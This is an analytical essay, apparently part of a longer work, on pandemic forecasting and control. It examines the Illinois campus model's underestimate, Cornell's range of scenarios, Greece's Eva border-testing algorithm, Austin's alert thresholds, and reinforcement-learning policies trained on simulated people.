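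### Tests, doors and isolation

*Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) is a retrospective account of the programme by the team that built and ran it. All students living in the area, and all staff who used campus buildings, had to give a saliva sample twice a week. A new laboratory on campus could process 20,000 samples a day. An app showed whether a user could enter a building. To be allowed in, people needed up-to-date tests, no recent positive result and no recent warning of exposure. Those who distrusted the app could use a web page instead. Infected students had to isolate, and the local health department traced their contacts, who had to quarantine. The university also required masks and moved many classes online.

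Staff checked each person's status at the one or two unlocked entrances to each teaching building, according to *Champaign-Urbana emergency orders fall short of researchers’ recommendations* (2020) by the local news site CU-CitizenAccess. These checks could keep an infected student out of a lecture but couldn't stop them from going to a party in a private flat.

### How the model represented students

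The university's agent-based model simulated the daily activities of 46,850 people. Their classes came from the real timetable for autumn 2019, but the modellers had to invent the rest of their schedules. They assumed that nobody skipped class, that about 7,000 students went to bars on Thursdays and at weekends, and that five of the 50 residents in each dormitory went to a party every night.

In the model, an infected person breathed out virus at a rate that depended on the place, with 4 units an hour in a quiet classroom and 150 in a bar. Someone who inhaled D units, adjusted for masks, became infected with probability 1 − e^(−D), which is 63 per cent for one unit. The modellers calibrated the balance between large droplets and fine airborne ones so that an unchecked epidemic doubled every 2.5 days, as cases in Chicago had in February and early March.

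In the simulation, results arrived after five hours, tests missed 11 per cent of infections, and contact tracers found half of an infected person's close contacts. A student who tested positive went into isolation and had no further contact with the others.

The main output was the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the model, it was close to 3 without precautions, and masks and distancing alone left it above 1. Adding tests twice a week lowered it to 0.35, and contact tracing and the app's exposure warnings brought it down to 0.19. These figures assumed that every student complied with testing, isolation and quarantine. Ranoa and colleagues also report a run with 60 per cent compliance, which gave 0.5.

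### Three forecasts and the count

Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, two physicists who led the campus modelling, presented their results on 6 August. Maslov said that without precautions everyone on campus would be infected within three or four weeks, but that the planned measures should keep cases that autumn below 500. He described that figure as a worst case, because the model assumed a lot of socialising off campus, but also called the calculations "crude", according to Illinois Newsroom's *U Of I Scientists Use COVID-19 Data To Make Predictions*.

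Other accounts give a forecast of 700. *Despite Mass Testing, University Of Illinois Sees Coronavirus Cases Rise*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, gives this figure for the whole semester. *U of I COVID-19 cases surge as total cases surpass 3,000* (CU-CitizenAccess, 2020) gives it for the period up to Thanksgiving, when teaching moved online. Neither explains how it relates to the figure of 500.

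A separate forecast covered only students who would already be infected when they arrived. The modellers used the prevalence of the virus in Illinois to estimate that entry tests would find about 300 cases. The university found 288 between 12 and 23 August. Just before classes began, the University of Illinois' *University working to contain predicted increase in on-campus COVID-19 cases* described the week's results as "very close" to the predictions. But the entry forecast depended on how common the virus was in students' home towns, so its accuracy was not evidence that students would behave on campus as the model assumed.

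The count passed 700 less than two weeks into the semester. The later figures below come from Knight's *College Professors Made Models Showing How Bad COVID-19 Would Be on Campus* (2020), the student newspaper The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University’s COVID-19 predictions* (2020), CU-CitizenAccess, and Illinois Newsroom's retrospective *What The University Of Illinois Learned From Reopening Amid The Pandemic*.

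| Date in 2020 | Cases on campus |
|---|---|
| 2 September | More than 700 since classes began on 24 August |
| 13 September | More than 1,800 since 16 August |
| 12 October | 2,645 since 15 August |
| 5 November | 3,421 since 15 August |
| Retrospective, around Thanksgiving | More than 3,800 |

The last figure includes employees. At least 3,091 of the cases were students, about 8 per cent of those living on or near campus. The student count alone was more than six times the lower forecast and more than four times the higher one.

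### Students who knew they were infected

Goldenfeld explained on 2 September that the models had allowed for parties and for people not wearing masks, but not for students who tested positive and then failed to isolate, ignored calls from health officials, or attended or even hosted parties. Ahmed Elbanna, another lead modeller, told The Daily Illini that the baseline scenario assumed that people who knew they were infected would isolate.

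This assumption was crucial because a test prevents infections only if the person acts on the result. Ranoa and colleagues calculated the effect of testing from how infectious a person is on each day after exposure. If everyone who tests positive isolates immediately, 71 per cent of onward infections still occur with weekly testing and 45 per cent with twice-weekly testing.

Suppose that masks and distancing have lowered the reproduction number to 1.8. Testing twice a week then cuts transmission to about 45% of that level, which brings the number down to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. But if the students responsible for a fifth of transmission ignore their results, the reproduction number is 1.8 × (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2), or about 1.0, and the outbreak persists. These students could be only a tenth of those infected, if each would infect twice as many people as the average student. A model that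 spreads non-compliance evenly over the campus would miss this.

However, the failure to isolate probably doesn't explain the whole error. The run that assumed 60 per cent compliance with testing, isolation and quarantine still predicted a reproduction number of only 0.5. (Goldenfeld's comments suggest that the published forecast did not use this run.) In reality, the estimated number was often between 0.75 and 0.85 even while cases were falling, and it rose above 1 in four periods that autumn.

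These differences greatly affect the total number of cases. When the reproduction number R stays below 1, each student who arrives infected leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including the student's own. The table applies this formula to 300 such arrivals and leaves out infections that people bring in later.

| Reproduction number | Total cases from 300 infected arrivals |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | 370 |
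| 0.5 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 1,500 |
| 0.9 | 3,000 |

Several other assumptions were too optimistic. Test results took an average of 11 hours instead of the assumed five, and students went an average of 4.4 days between tests instead of 3.5. Rebecca Smith, an epidemiologist on the team, told Illinois Newsroom that contact tracing had been slower than the modellers assumed and that students had left town more often than expected, probably bringing the virus back. Elbanna thought that delayed test results had probably mattered less than large parties and people breaking isolation.

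In October the team reran the model to find the level of compliance that would reproduce the observed cases. It was generally between 50 and 70 per cent, depending on how many infections came in from outside each day. Low compliance with few imported cases can produce much the same curve as higher compliance with many, so the case count alone isn't enough to determine how much of the error came from students who broke isolation.

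### Whether the modellers could have known

Records from before August could not show how many Illinois students would defy an isolation order under this programme. The university had run a pilot in July, which Ranoa and colleagues call encouraging, but most undergraduates were still away. Defying the order is part of the behavioural response to the policy, because the policy created the order.

But the modellers could have considered the possibility that students would not comply, even without data on it. Brent Roberts, who directed the university's Center for Social and Behavioral Science, wrote on 16 August that the university should plan for more non-complying students than it cared to admit. The University of Illinois' *COVID-19 briefing*, an account of the 6 August presentation, lists three things that could change the predictions: better methods, the prevalence of the virus in the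 wider population, and the state's reopening plan. The list does not include student behaviour, although every speaker stressed that compliance was important.

Smith later told The Daily Illini that models need numbers and that the team did not like to make them up where data did not exist. That reluctance is reasonable, but assuming that everyone isolates also means making up a number, 100 per cent, which is the most favourable one possible.

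### The rival forecast

Two other researchers at the university, Eric Jakobsson and Santiago Núñez-Corrales, predicted at least 2,000 cases that autumn unless bars and restaurants again stopped serving indoors. In August they wrote to the councils of Champaign and Urbana, the two cities around the campus, recommending that bars and restaurants be limited to takeaway and delivery until 8 September. They estimated that without this limit there could be 800 more cases, 80 more hospitalisations and four more deaths.

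*The Epidemiology Workbench* (Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson, 2020) describes an agent-based model of Champaign and Urbana, with about 100,000 summer residents and 30,000 returning students. Its 1,000 agents, each representing about 100 people, move around a grid and can infect others at the same point. The students arrive with a higher infection rate than the residents, and agents can break quarantine. The published scenarios include a single week of mass testing, whereas the university planned to test throughout the semester.

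The forecast of 2,000 assumed that bars and restaurants would stay open indoors. Goldenfeld and Maslov's model also included thousands of students going to bars, but it assumed that repeated testing and prompt isolation would contain the infections they caught there. The two forecasts therefore differed mainly in how far they assumed testing could make up for open bars.

The rival forecast was closer to the campus count, but this is weak evidence that the model behind it was better. The forecast's condition was only partly met, since Champaign banned indoor service near the campus at the start of the semester but allowed it elsewhere. The model also covered the whole community, and cases in Champaign County rose by about 5,300 between 15 August and 3 November. A forecast of "at least 2,000" is consistent with that rise, but also with one of 20,000.

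On 4 September Jakobsson wrote that "if the positives won't isolate, it all falls apart," and that it had never occurred to him and his colleague that a significant number of people would refuse confinement.

### How testing exposed the error

The university found the error quickly because its testing programme measured the quantity that the model had forecast. On 30 August, 2.86 per cent of the people tested were new cases. More than 95 per cent of new cases were undergraduates, and some were concentrated in buildings where the university had reports of gatherings. According to Smith, testing only people with symptoms would have missed most of the infections.

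On 2 September the university told undergraduates that for two weeks they should leave home only for essential activities, such as classes and grocery shopping. It began testing students in the worst-affected buildings three times a week and cut testing of staff and graduate students to once a week. It also sent text messages to get infected students into isolation faster. About 100 students and organisations faced discipline, some for breaking quarantine. The City of Champaign (2020) extended its restrictions on indoor service near the campus to 16 September.

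By 12 September the daily rate of new cases had fallen to 0.25 per cent. Ranoa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much each measure contributed. Some of the decline might have happened anyway as start-of-semester parties tailed off. Cases rose three more times during the semester and quickly fell again each time. In spring the university required returning students to quarantine until they had two negative tests. It also brought in social scientists, who used surveys and focus groups to learn why students made their choices.

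### A wrong forecast and a wrong decision

Smith defended the modelling by saying that it was meant to compare scenarios, never to predict the number of cases, and that people had wrongly taken the figure of 500 as a forecast. Goldenfeld argued in September that no model could have predicted illegal parties, and that 10 to 30 cases a day would be a very good outcome for a large university that tested so often.

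The first argument is largely right about how to use such a model, but it doesn't justify how the team presented the forecast. Maslov had called fewer than 500 cases a worst case, which encourages people to treat that number as an upper limit. The second argument is weaker, because a model can include a share of students who break the rules without predicting a particular party.

When a forecast turns out wrong, the decision based on it was wrong only if another option was better given what people could have known at the time. The decision to reopen with frequent testing depended mainly on whether the university could keep the reproduction number below 1, with extra restrictions if necessary. Both 0.19 and 0.8 meet that condition, although 0.8 means four times as many cases. In Parker's terms, the model may have been adequate for choosing how often to test but inadequate for predicting the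 total number of cases.

Even when a policy is sound, a forecast that is too low can lead to bad decisions about how to carry it out. A university that expects 500 cases in a semester will arrange fewer isolation rooms and contact tracers than one that expects 1,000 in two weeks.

The outcome gives the policy some support. Nobody in the campus community was hospitalized or died because of COVID-19 that autumn, but most of those infected were young, so few would have become seriously ill under any policy. Contact tracing found no evidence of spread in classrooms, and Julie Pryde, who ran the local health department, said student cases appeared to have stayed on campus.

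Ranoa and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that the testing programme reduced cases and deaths in the surrounding county. They compared 251 counties with large universities, adjusting for age, social vulnerability and state. Champaign County had 32.5 per cent fewer cases than their model predicted, and its death rate was less than a quarter of the predicted rate. But the programme covered only about a quarter of the county's population, most of it young, so it is hard to see how it could have prevented three-quarters of the expected deaths and only a third of the cases. Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson also noted that local mortality was low before the students came back. The difference in deaths probably has other causes, such as how well the county protected its older residents.

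Judging the decision also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Maslov's comparison was with a campus that took no precautions, which the university was not considering. Teaching online was a more realistic alternative, but some students would still have come back to the town.

### Cornell's range of forecasts

Cornell University did compare these two options. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* (Frazier, Cashore and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulations behind the university's plan for the same autumn. The model tracked the number of people in each group and stage of infection instead of following individuals. It was simpler than the Illinois model, but the Cornell team put much more work into finding out how wrong its forecasts could be.

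The team set a plausible range for each uncertain parameter, such as how easily the virus spread and how many infections a test would miss, then ran the model with 2,000 combinations of values. In a baseline case with about 250 infections, varying some of these parameters individually across their ranges changed the total by more than 500. No single forecast could be reliable, so the team asked how often the university would have to test to keep the outbreak under control across most of the plausible values.

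With tests twice a week, infections stayed below 1,000 in all but the most pessimistic scenarios. More frequent testing kept them low even in a scenario that the team thought had only a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded. Cornell's leaders therefore decided to test as often as they reliably could if they reopened. The team also simulated rules for closing the campus if cases passed a set number within a set number of weeks.

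The researchers then compared reopening with online teaching. Many students had already signed leases in Ithaca, and a survey showed that they planned to come even if teaching was online. The university would then have less power to make them take tests. In 200 randomly drawn combinations of parameters, reopening almost always led to fewer infections than online teaching, and where it led to more, the difference was small.

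Cornell reopened and had fewer than 250 infections that autumn, close to the team's middle scenario. Frazier and colleagues call the close match accidental and consider it more important that the outcome fell within their range. After refitting the model to the autumn's data, they estimated that online teaching could have kept infections as low only if more than 80 per cent of the returning students had kept taking their tests all semester.

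Cornell's model also assumed that everyone who tested positive would isolate, so the researchers had not foreseen the behaviour that surprised Illinois. But an infected student who ignores a positive result spreads the virus much like one whose test wrongly came back negative. The researchers had simulated the plan with less accurate tests, which partly covered this possibility. They also chose a more comfortable but less sensitive nasal swab because they feared that students would avoid an unpleasant one.

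The difference in outcomes doesn't show how much the better analysis helped. Ithaca is several hours' drive from any major city and had less of the virus than much of the country. Cornell could isolate students in a hotel on campus, and Frazier and colleagues report that its students were largely willing to follow the rules. Illinois might have had its September outbreak even with Cornell's methods, but its leaders would have had a range of forecasts to plan for and a preset case count at which to act.

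## Border testing in Greece and alert thresholds in Austin

In the summer of 2020, Greece used an algorithm called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for the coronavirus. Starting that May, Austin, Texas, tightened and relaxed its pandemic measures when hospital admissions crossed thresholds that researchers had chosen by simulation. Both controllers ran on live data for months, so new observations could correct their starting assumptions, much as testing at Illinois revealed the students who did not isolate. Mistakes were easier to correct in Greece, where a wrong choice wasted a test, than in Austin, where infections kept multiplying while the data came in.

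### How Eva chose whom to test

*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Eva ran at all 40 points of entry to Greece from 6 August to 1 November. Each household had to submit a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age and gender of the person filling in the form. In August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 forms a day and selected about 17 per cent of arriving households for a test.

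Eva sorted travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Once a week the program searched the latest results for regions with clearly more infections than the rest of their country and made each a separate type. Age and gender never improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household.

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so the raw percentages were very unreliable. Guessing zero for every country would have given a smaller average error. Eva therefore blended each type's own results with those of other countries under the same travel rules:

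estimated prevalence = (α + positives) / (α + β + tests).

Here α and β act like counts of positive and negative results borrowed from the other countries. Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 199.6, which corresponds to a prevalence of 0.2 per cent. If one of 50 travellers tests positive, the raw rate is 2 per cent but the estimate is only 0.56 per cent. If 100 of 5,000 test positive, the raw rate is still 2 per cent but the estimate is 1.93 per cent, because the type's own results far outnumber the borrowed ones.

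A program that tested only the types with the highest estimates would soon have no recent results for the others, and could miss a sudden rise among them. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Eva ranked the types by a score λ that rewards uncertainty as well as risk. In its simplest form, λ solves

λ = (1 − γ) E[p] + γ E[max(p, λ)],

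where p is the type's unknown prevalence, E is an average over its plausible values, and γ is the weight on later results. With γ = 0.9, a type known to have a prevalence of 0.2 per cent scores 0.2 per cent. A type with a 10 per cent chance of a 2 per cent prevalence, and otherwise no infections, has the same average but scores 1.05 per cent. Testing it may reveal a group worth testing heavily.

Delayed results complicated this. Eva chose more than 5,000 travellers a day for testing, and laboratories took up to two days to report. Without new results, the type with the highest score would have kept that score, and Eva would have continued assigning tests to it. So each time Eva assigned a test, it added the expected result to α and β, for example 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty, so the score fell and Eva assigned tests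 to other types too. Eva treated tests still at the laboratory in the same way.

About 40 per cent of the tests went to travellers who would have been skipped by a program selecting only those with the highest current estimates of prevalence. As a result, the average estimated prevalence among the people tested was about 20 per cent lower than it could have been that day.

### How many more infections it found

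Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated what it would have found. They used inverse propensity weighting, which multiplies each detected infection by the traveller's chance of being tested under random testing, divided by their chance under Eva.

For example, 10,000 travellers might arrive from each of two countries. Eva tests 3,000 from the first and finds 30 infections, then tests 1,000 from the second and finds 2. Random testing with the same 4,000 tests would cover 2,000 travellers from each country. At the same infection rates, it would find about 20 infections among travellers from the first country and 4 among those from the second, for a total of 24. Eva found 32, or 1.33 times as many.

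The table gives the real ratios. The last three alternatives send more tests to travellers from countries with worse official statistics.

| Alternative to Eva | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests that were positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Eva's advantage shrank in October because fewer travellers came and Greece could test 31 per cent of them, up from 18 per cent. Choosing whom to test matters less when a country can test a larger share of arrivals.

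This is stronger evidence than most controllers in earlier sections have. Eva picked travellers at random within each type, so the people it tested fairly represented those it didn't test. But the 1.85 estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 1.4 to 2.7 at two standard deviations either side. The calculation also pools all ports, which assumes that Germans landing in Athens were as likely to be infected as Germans landing on Kos. And the researchers had to estimate how many people arrived, because many who filled in a form never travelled.

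We can also infer little from the ratio about the epidemic inside Greece. Random tests of 18 per cent of arrivals would catch about 18 per cent of infected travellers, so by that ratio Eva probably caught only about a third. Fair Observer reports that Bastani thinks Eva helped keep Greek case numbers very low for most of the summer, but also that Greece locked down again in November after a spike. Finding more infected travellers must have helped somewhat, but nobody has measured how much.

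### Why Eva needed no simulated society

Eva contained no model of how the virus spreads or how people behave. It did not need one to choose tests, because testing a traveller in Athens does not change how many people are infected in Belgrade. Each day's tests changed the data available for the next day's decisions, but hardly affected infection rates among the travellers who arrived. A lockdown controller does need such a model, because every restriction changes the later course of the epidemic.

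Field data were also better than official statistics. Bastani and colleagues trained models to predict from those statistics whether travellers from a country had a prevalence above 0.5 per cent. Given one high-risk and one low-risk case, the models ranked them correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Allowing for fixed differences between countries raised this to 62 per cent. Some of the failure may come from noise in Eva's own estimates, which served as the correct answers. Still, a simulator calibrated to official statistics would have been a poor guide to which travellers were carrying the virus across the border.

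Eva's estimates lagged by more than the two-day laboratory delay because they averaged 14 days of results. A typical result was more than nine days old. If infections in a country had doubled overnight, the estimate would have taken about nine days to show half the increase. This lag was tolerable because it only meant that some tests went to the wrong people.

Travellers' behaviour mattered more when Greece required arrivals from ten countries to test negative before departure. Arrivals from those countries fell by an estimated 39 per cent within a week. Eva only suggested countries for the rule, and officials decided. Acting on Eva's warnings meant imposing the rule nine days before official data would have prompted it. Bastani and colleagues estimate that this earlier start kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7 per cent of the number Eva caught. This figure is less certain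 than the 1.85 because it relies on a model of who would have travelled without the rule.

### How a simulation set Austin's thresholds

Austin's controller was a simple rule under which officials moved to a stricter stage when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions crossed a threshold. The simulation was used to choose the thresholds.

In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) fitted a compartmental model, which like Cornell's counts the people in each stage of infection, to Austin's hospital data. They estimated that the city's four alert stages reduced transmission by between 51 per cent in the loosest and 78 per cent in the strictest. They then searched for the alert thresholds that imposed the smallest social burden while keeping intensive care within capacity in at least 95 per cent of 300 simulated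 epidemics. They weighted a day in each alert stage ten times as heavily as a day in the stage below, so one day of lockdown, the strictest stage, counted as much as 1,000 days in the loosest.

The best thresholds were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. The table compares them with other rules in 300 new simulations.

| Rule | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity | Median days in strictest stage |
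|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 2.7% | 14 |
| Optimised, two stages | 1.7% | 65 |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 20% | 0 |
| French rule, based on share of intensive-care beds in use | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard rule, based on new cases | 0% | 42 |

The French rule did badly on both measures because it responded only when intensive-care beds filled, which happens late. But the comparison favours the optimised rule, because the same model was used to set its thresholds and to evaluate them.

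The simulation assumed 331 intensive-care beds for COVID-19 patients, but in October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate to 200 because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. Under the old thresholds, the median simulated epidemic peaked at 255 patients, so the team reran the optimisation and recommended acting earlier. Officials delayed the announcement until admissions began to rise, to avoid undermining public trust. In November they lowered the trigger for Stage 4 of the city's five public stages from 40 admissions to 30, as Community Impact's *Austin and Travis County move to stage 4 coronavirus risk* (2020) reported.

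### What happened in Austin

The seven-day average passed 50 on 21 December, and the city entered Stage 5, the strictest, two days later. The number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190 on 12 January, just below the limit of 200, according to *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022).

The real Stage 5 was much weaker than the simulated one. The model's strictest stage was a shelter-in-place order with no public gatherings or travel, whereas CultureMap Austin's *Austin enters final Stage 5 in risk-based coronavirus guidelines* calls the city's stages recommendations. According to The Texas Tribune's *Austin won’t be allowed to restrict dining-in at restaurants* (2021), local leaders ordered restaurants to stop serving indoors late at night over the New Year holiday, but the governor told restaurants to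 stay open and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order. Several bars had stayed open on New Year's Eve despite the order. A state order limiting restaurant capacity took effect in Austin only on 10 January.

It is hard to tell how much Stage 5 contributed to the turnaround. Admissions ran about 6 days ahead of the intensive-care count and 11 or 12 days behind infections. Counting back from 12 January puts the peak in new infections around Christmas, within days of the announcement. But Fox and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number probably stayed at or above 1 until 18 January, which suggests a later peak. Neither method is precise enough to separate the effect of the new stage from the effects of the holidays, the state order or people's own fear.

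In the summer of 2020, people in Austin seem to have acted before Stage 5, the strictest stage, began. The estimated reproduction number peaked at 1.7 on 6 June, nine days before the city's mask order and 20 days before Fox and colleagues date the start of Stage 5. That start date is uncertain, because Fox 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health revises risk-based guidelines chart*, apparently from the same summer, reports that officials changed the triggers so that the community could remain in Stage 4 for longer.

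The team's published forecasts were too high at both peaks. Over the first year, the 95 per cent prediction intervals for hospital patients three weeks ahead contained 88 per cent of the observed values, and the largest errors came shortly after Austin moved to Stage 5. Fox and colleagues suggest that city leaders used the pessimistic forecasts to urge caution, and that people's response then made the forecasts wrong. If so, this was performative prediction that benefited the public, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether such a forecast helped.

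Officials later applied the thresholds loosely. At one point they kept the city in Stage 4 when admissions averaged 29, although the threshold was 40, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health moves away from COVID hospital admissions as key indicator*. During the Delta wave of August 2021, they declared Stage 5 when the average had already reached 67, as CultureMap Austin's *Austin officially moves back to Stage 5 risk level for COVID-19* reported. By then the threshold was a range from 50 to 90, depending on how fast admissions were rising. When the city returned to Stage 5 in January 2022, the mayor asked for more vigilance but acknowledged that "we are all tired", according to Community Impact's *Austin Travis County shifts into stage 5 coronavirus risk* (2022).

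Yang and colleagues point out that by March 2021 the county around Austin had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in the county around Houston. This is encouraging, but the counties differ in age, income and other respects. Austin's mayor and its chief medical officer also co-wrote the paper. The alerts probably helped by giving officials and residents one clear number to watch. There is little evidence that the particular thresholds mattered as much as the simulation implied.

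### Lockdown controllers tested only in simulation

Two epidemiologists from the Austin project also helped build a controller that learned its own rule. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) created an agent-based simulation of a town of 1,000 people who go to work, school, shops and social events. Each day the controller receives noisy test results and the number of people in hospital, then raises restrictions by one stage, lowers them by one or leaves them unchanged. It trained for about a million steps, or more than 2,700 simulated years at one step per day.

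The daily reward is, apart from a small penalty for changing stage,

−0.4 × (share by which critical patients exceed capacity) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5,

where stage runs from 0 to 4. Exceeding hospital capacity by 25 per cent for a day therefore costs as much as a day of full lockdown. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the cost of restrictions arbitrary and say that policymakers would have to supply real values. The learned policy beat the best hand-written rule on every measure they reported, and also worked in a simulated town of 10,000.

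The simulator was fitted to far less real-world data than Austin's model. Kompella and colleagues calibrated one parameter, the average spread rate, so that deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden. They chose the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have fitted too. They picked Sweden because its restrictions were light and its epidemic therefore "natural". But many Swedes presumably took precautions without being ordered to. If so, the calibrated spread rate already includes some voluntary caution, and the simulator adds the effect of restrictions on top.

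Each simulated person also has a fixed probability of breaking the rules, so the model does not account for people complying less when bored or more when afraid. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept, and nobody has used the policy in a real community.

More recently, Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, updated their epidemic model as intensive-care data arrived and chose restrictions based on many plausible versions of it. Over 300 simulated days in England, their controllers put substantially less load on intensive care than the government's actual measures did. The updating is an improvement, but the comparison is between a simulated population and a real one, because the English public never had a chance to respond to these controllers.

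### Voluntary caution and fatigue

If a model leaves out voluntary caution, its estimate of a restriction's effect can include a reduction in spread that would have happened anyway. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.5/(1 + A/100), where A is the number of daily hospital admissions people hear about. Caution alone then stops growth at 50 admissions. If the city imposes a useless restriction at that point, a model that omits caution will show the restriction cutting the reproduction number from 1.5 to 1. If the city next imposes it at 10 admissions, the model will predict 1 again, but the true number will be 1.36.

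Fatigue works the other way. If it later takes three times as many admissions to make people equally cautious, growth stops only at 150.

Real records also mix the effects of rules with the effects of danger. *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026), a Dutch study, points out that governments tightened rules when the pandemic was severe, so earlier research could not tell which had changed behaviour. Austin has the same problem because Yang and colleagues estimated the effects of its stages from a period that included the frightening first spring. They warned that future effects might change with the public's willingness to comply. Their pilot study, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (2020), had already acknowledged that nobody could predict the rebound from public fatigue, yet it based its policies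 on a constant rebound.

Evidence from England suggests that official rules had a larger influence. *Pandemic risk-related behaviour change in England from June 2020 to March 2022* (2025), based on more than two million people, found that behaviour closely followed government restrictions, with strong signs of fatigue by the end. This match in timing cannot rule out fear as a cause, but it makes it hard to argue that people ignored the rules.

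Some modellers now include these responses in their models. In *Impact of opinion dynamics on recurrent pandemic waves* (2025), simulated people keep their distance when the risk they perceive from recent cases exceeds a threshold, and return to normal when it falls. In *Impact of adherence and stringency on the effectiveness of lockdown measures* (2025), fatigue arises from the course of the simulated epidemic, whereas some earlier models imposed it from outside. This model is deliberately simple and intended for qualitative insight, so it can show that fatigue might cause a long lockdown to fail, but it can't predict when Austin's residents would stop complying.

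Fox and colleagues tracked people's movement with mobile phone data and re-estimated every day how much transmission accompanied a given amount of movement. By February 2021, the same amount of movement came with 62 per cent less transmission than in early 2020, presumably because of masks, distancing and other precautions. This method doesn't require a theory of how fear or fatigue affects people, but it detects changes in behaviour only after they happen.

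### When feedback corrects a wrong model too late

Suppose a city has 12 admissions a day and its simulator predicts growth of 5 per cent a day. One plan imposes restrictions on day 29, when the simulator expects 50 admissions. The other waits for admissions to reach 50, whenever that happens. Restrictions stop the growth in infections immediately, but admissions keep rising for 12 days because they reflect earlier infections.

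| True daily growth | Day admissions reach 50 | Peak if the city acts at 50 admissions | Peak if it acts on day 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48 | 71 | 41 |
| 5% | 29 | 90 | 90 |
| 7% | 21 | 113 | 195 |
| 10% | 15 | 157 | 612 |

The threshold rule is much safer when the simulator underestimates growth, because the city reacts to the actual epidemic. But the peak is still the threshold multiplied by (1 + g)^d, where g is daily growth and d is the total delay in days. At 10 per cent daily growth, another week of delay nearly doubles the peak, from 157 to 306.

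Runge, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, found the same problem in a more detailed simulation of Chicago. Acting seven days late raised the probability of exceeding intensive-care capacity by 10 to 60 per cent. Stronger restrictions could not make up for the delay, because the patients who would fill the beds were already infected.

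A city can compensate by acting earlier, but it needs a model to decide how much earlier. To keep the example's peak under 100 at 10 per cent growth, it would have to act at about 32 admissions. At 3 per cent growth, it could wait until 70. Feedback therefore makes the exact growth rate less important, but the city still has to judge the fastest growth it might face.

Late data can also lead a city to keep restrictions too long and then reimpose them too late, because hospital admissions rise and fall some time after infections do. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) analyses restrictions tied to hospital and intensive-care numbers and finds that such a system can be stable or unstable, depending on its parameters. Austin's simulated rule required at least two weeks in each stage, which prevents rapid switching but adds delay when conditions change.

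More data cannot help if the controller has no effective action left. Austin reached the threshold for its strictest stage in December 2020, but within ten days the state's highest court blocked the city's limits on restaurants. Any further reduction in contacts then depended on the state or on residents choosing to stay home.

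## Policies trained on simulated people and tested on real ones

The lockdown controllers were never tested on real people, but a few laboratory experiments have included that step. Researchers recorded how people behaved in a small game, built simulated players from the records, trained a policy on those players and then recruited new people to play under it.

### A policy that had to win votes

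Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a policy to divide money among four strangers who meet online (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Everyone privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a referee divides it. If the referee divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns most by keeping everything, although the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. Contributions fell from round to round under that rule.

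The simulated players were neural networks that predicted a person's next contribution from everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts. The team fitted them to pilot games with about 4,000 people, played under many different rules, including earlier versions of the AI policy. A separate formula made each simulated player more likely to vote for the rule that had paid it more relative to its endowment, because relative payout best predicted real votes in the pilots. The team then used reinforcement learning, over more than ten million simulated games, to search for the policy that would win the most votes against the strongest rival from a simulated tournament.

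New groups of real people played ten rounds under the AI policy and ten under a rival policy, then voted on which policy to use when they played again for more money.

| Rival | Votes for the AI policy |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| Payout depends on the fraction of their coins a player contributed | 54.5% |
| Policy trained on "rational" simulated players | 57.2% |
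| Human referees, trained for about an hour | 63.3% |

The AI policy beat all of them except in one case. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, its share against the third rule in the table was 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

The fourth comparison is the most useful for judging simulators, because the two policies differed only in the simulated people they were trained on. One policy was trained on players that imitated humans, and the other on rational players that adjusted their contributions every round to raise their own immediate earnings. The policy trained on rational players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When it was tested on real people, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everybody earned less. But when all four players started with 10 coins, the two policies did about equally well, so a researcher who had tested only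 that case would have concluded that human data were unnecessary.

### Keeping a shared pool from running dry

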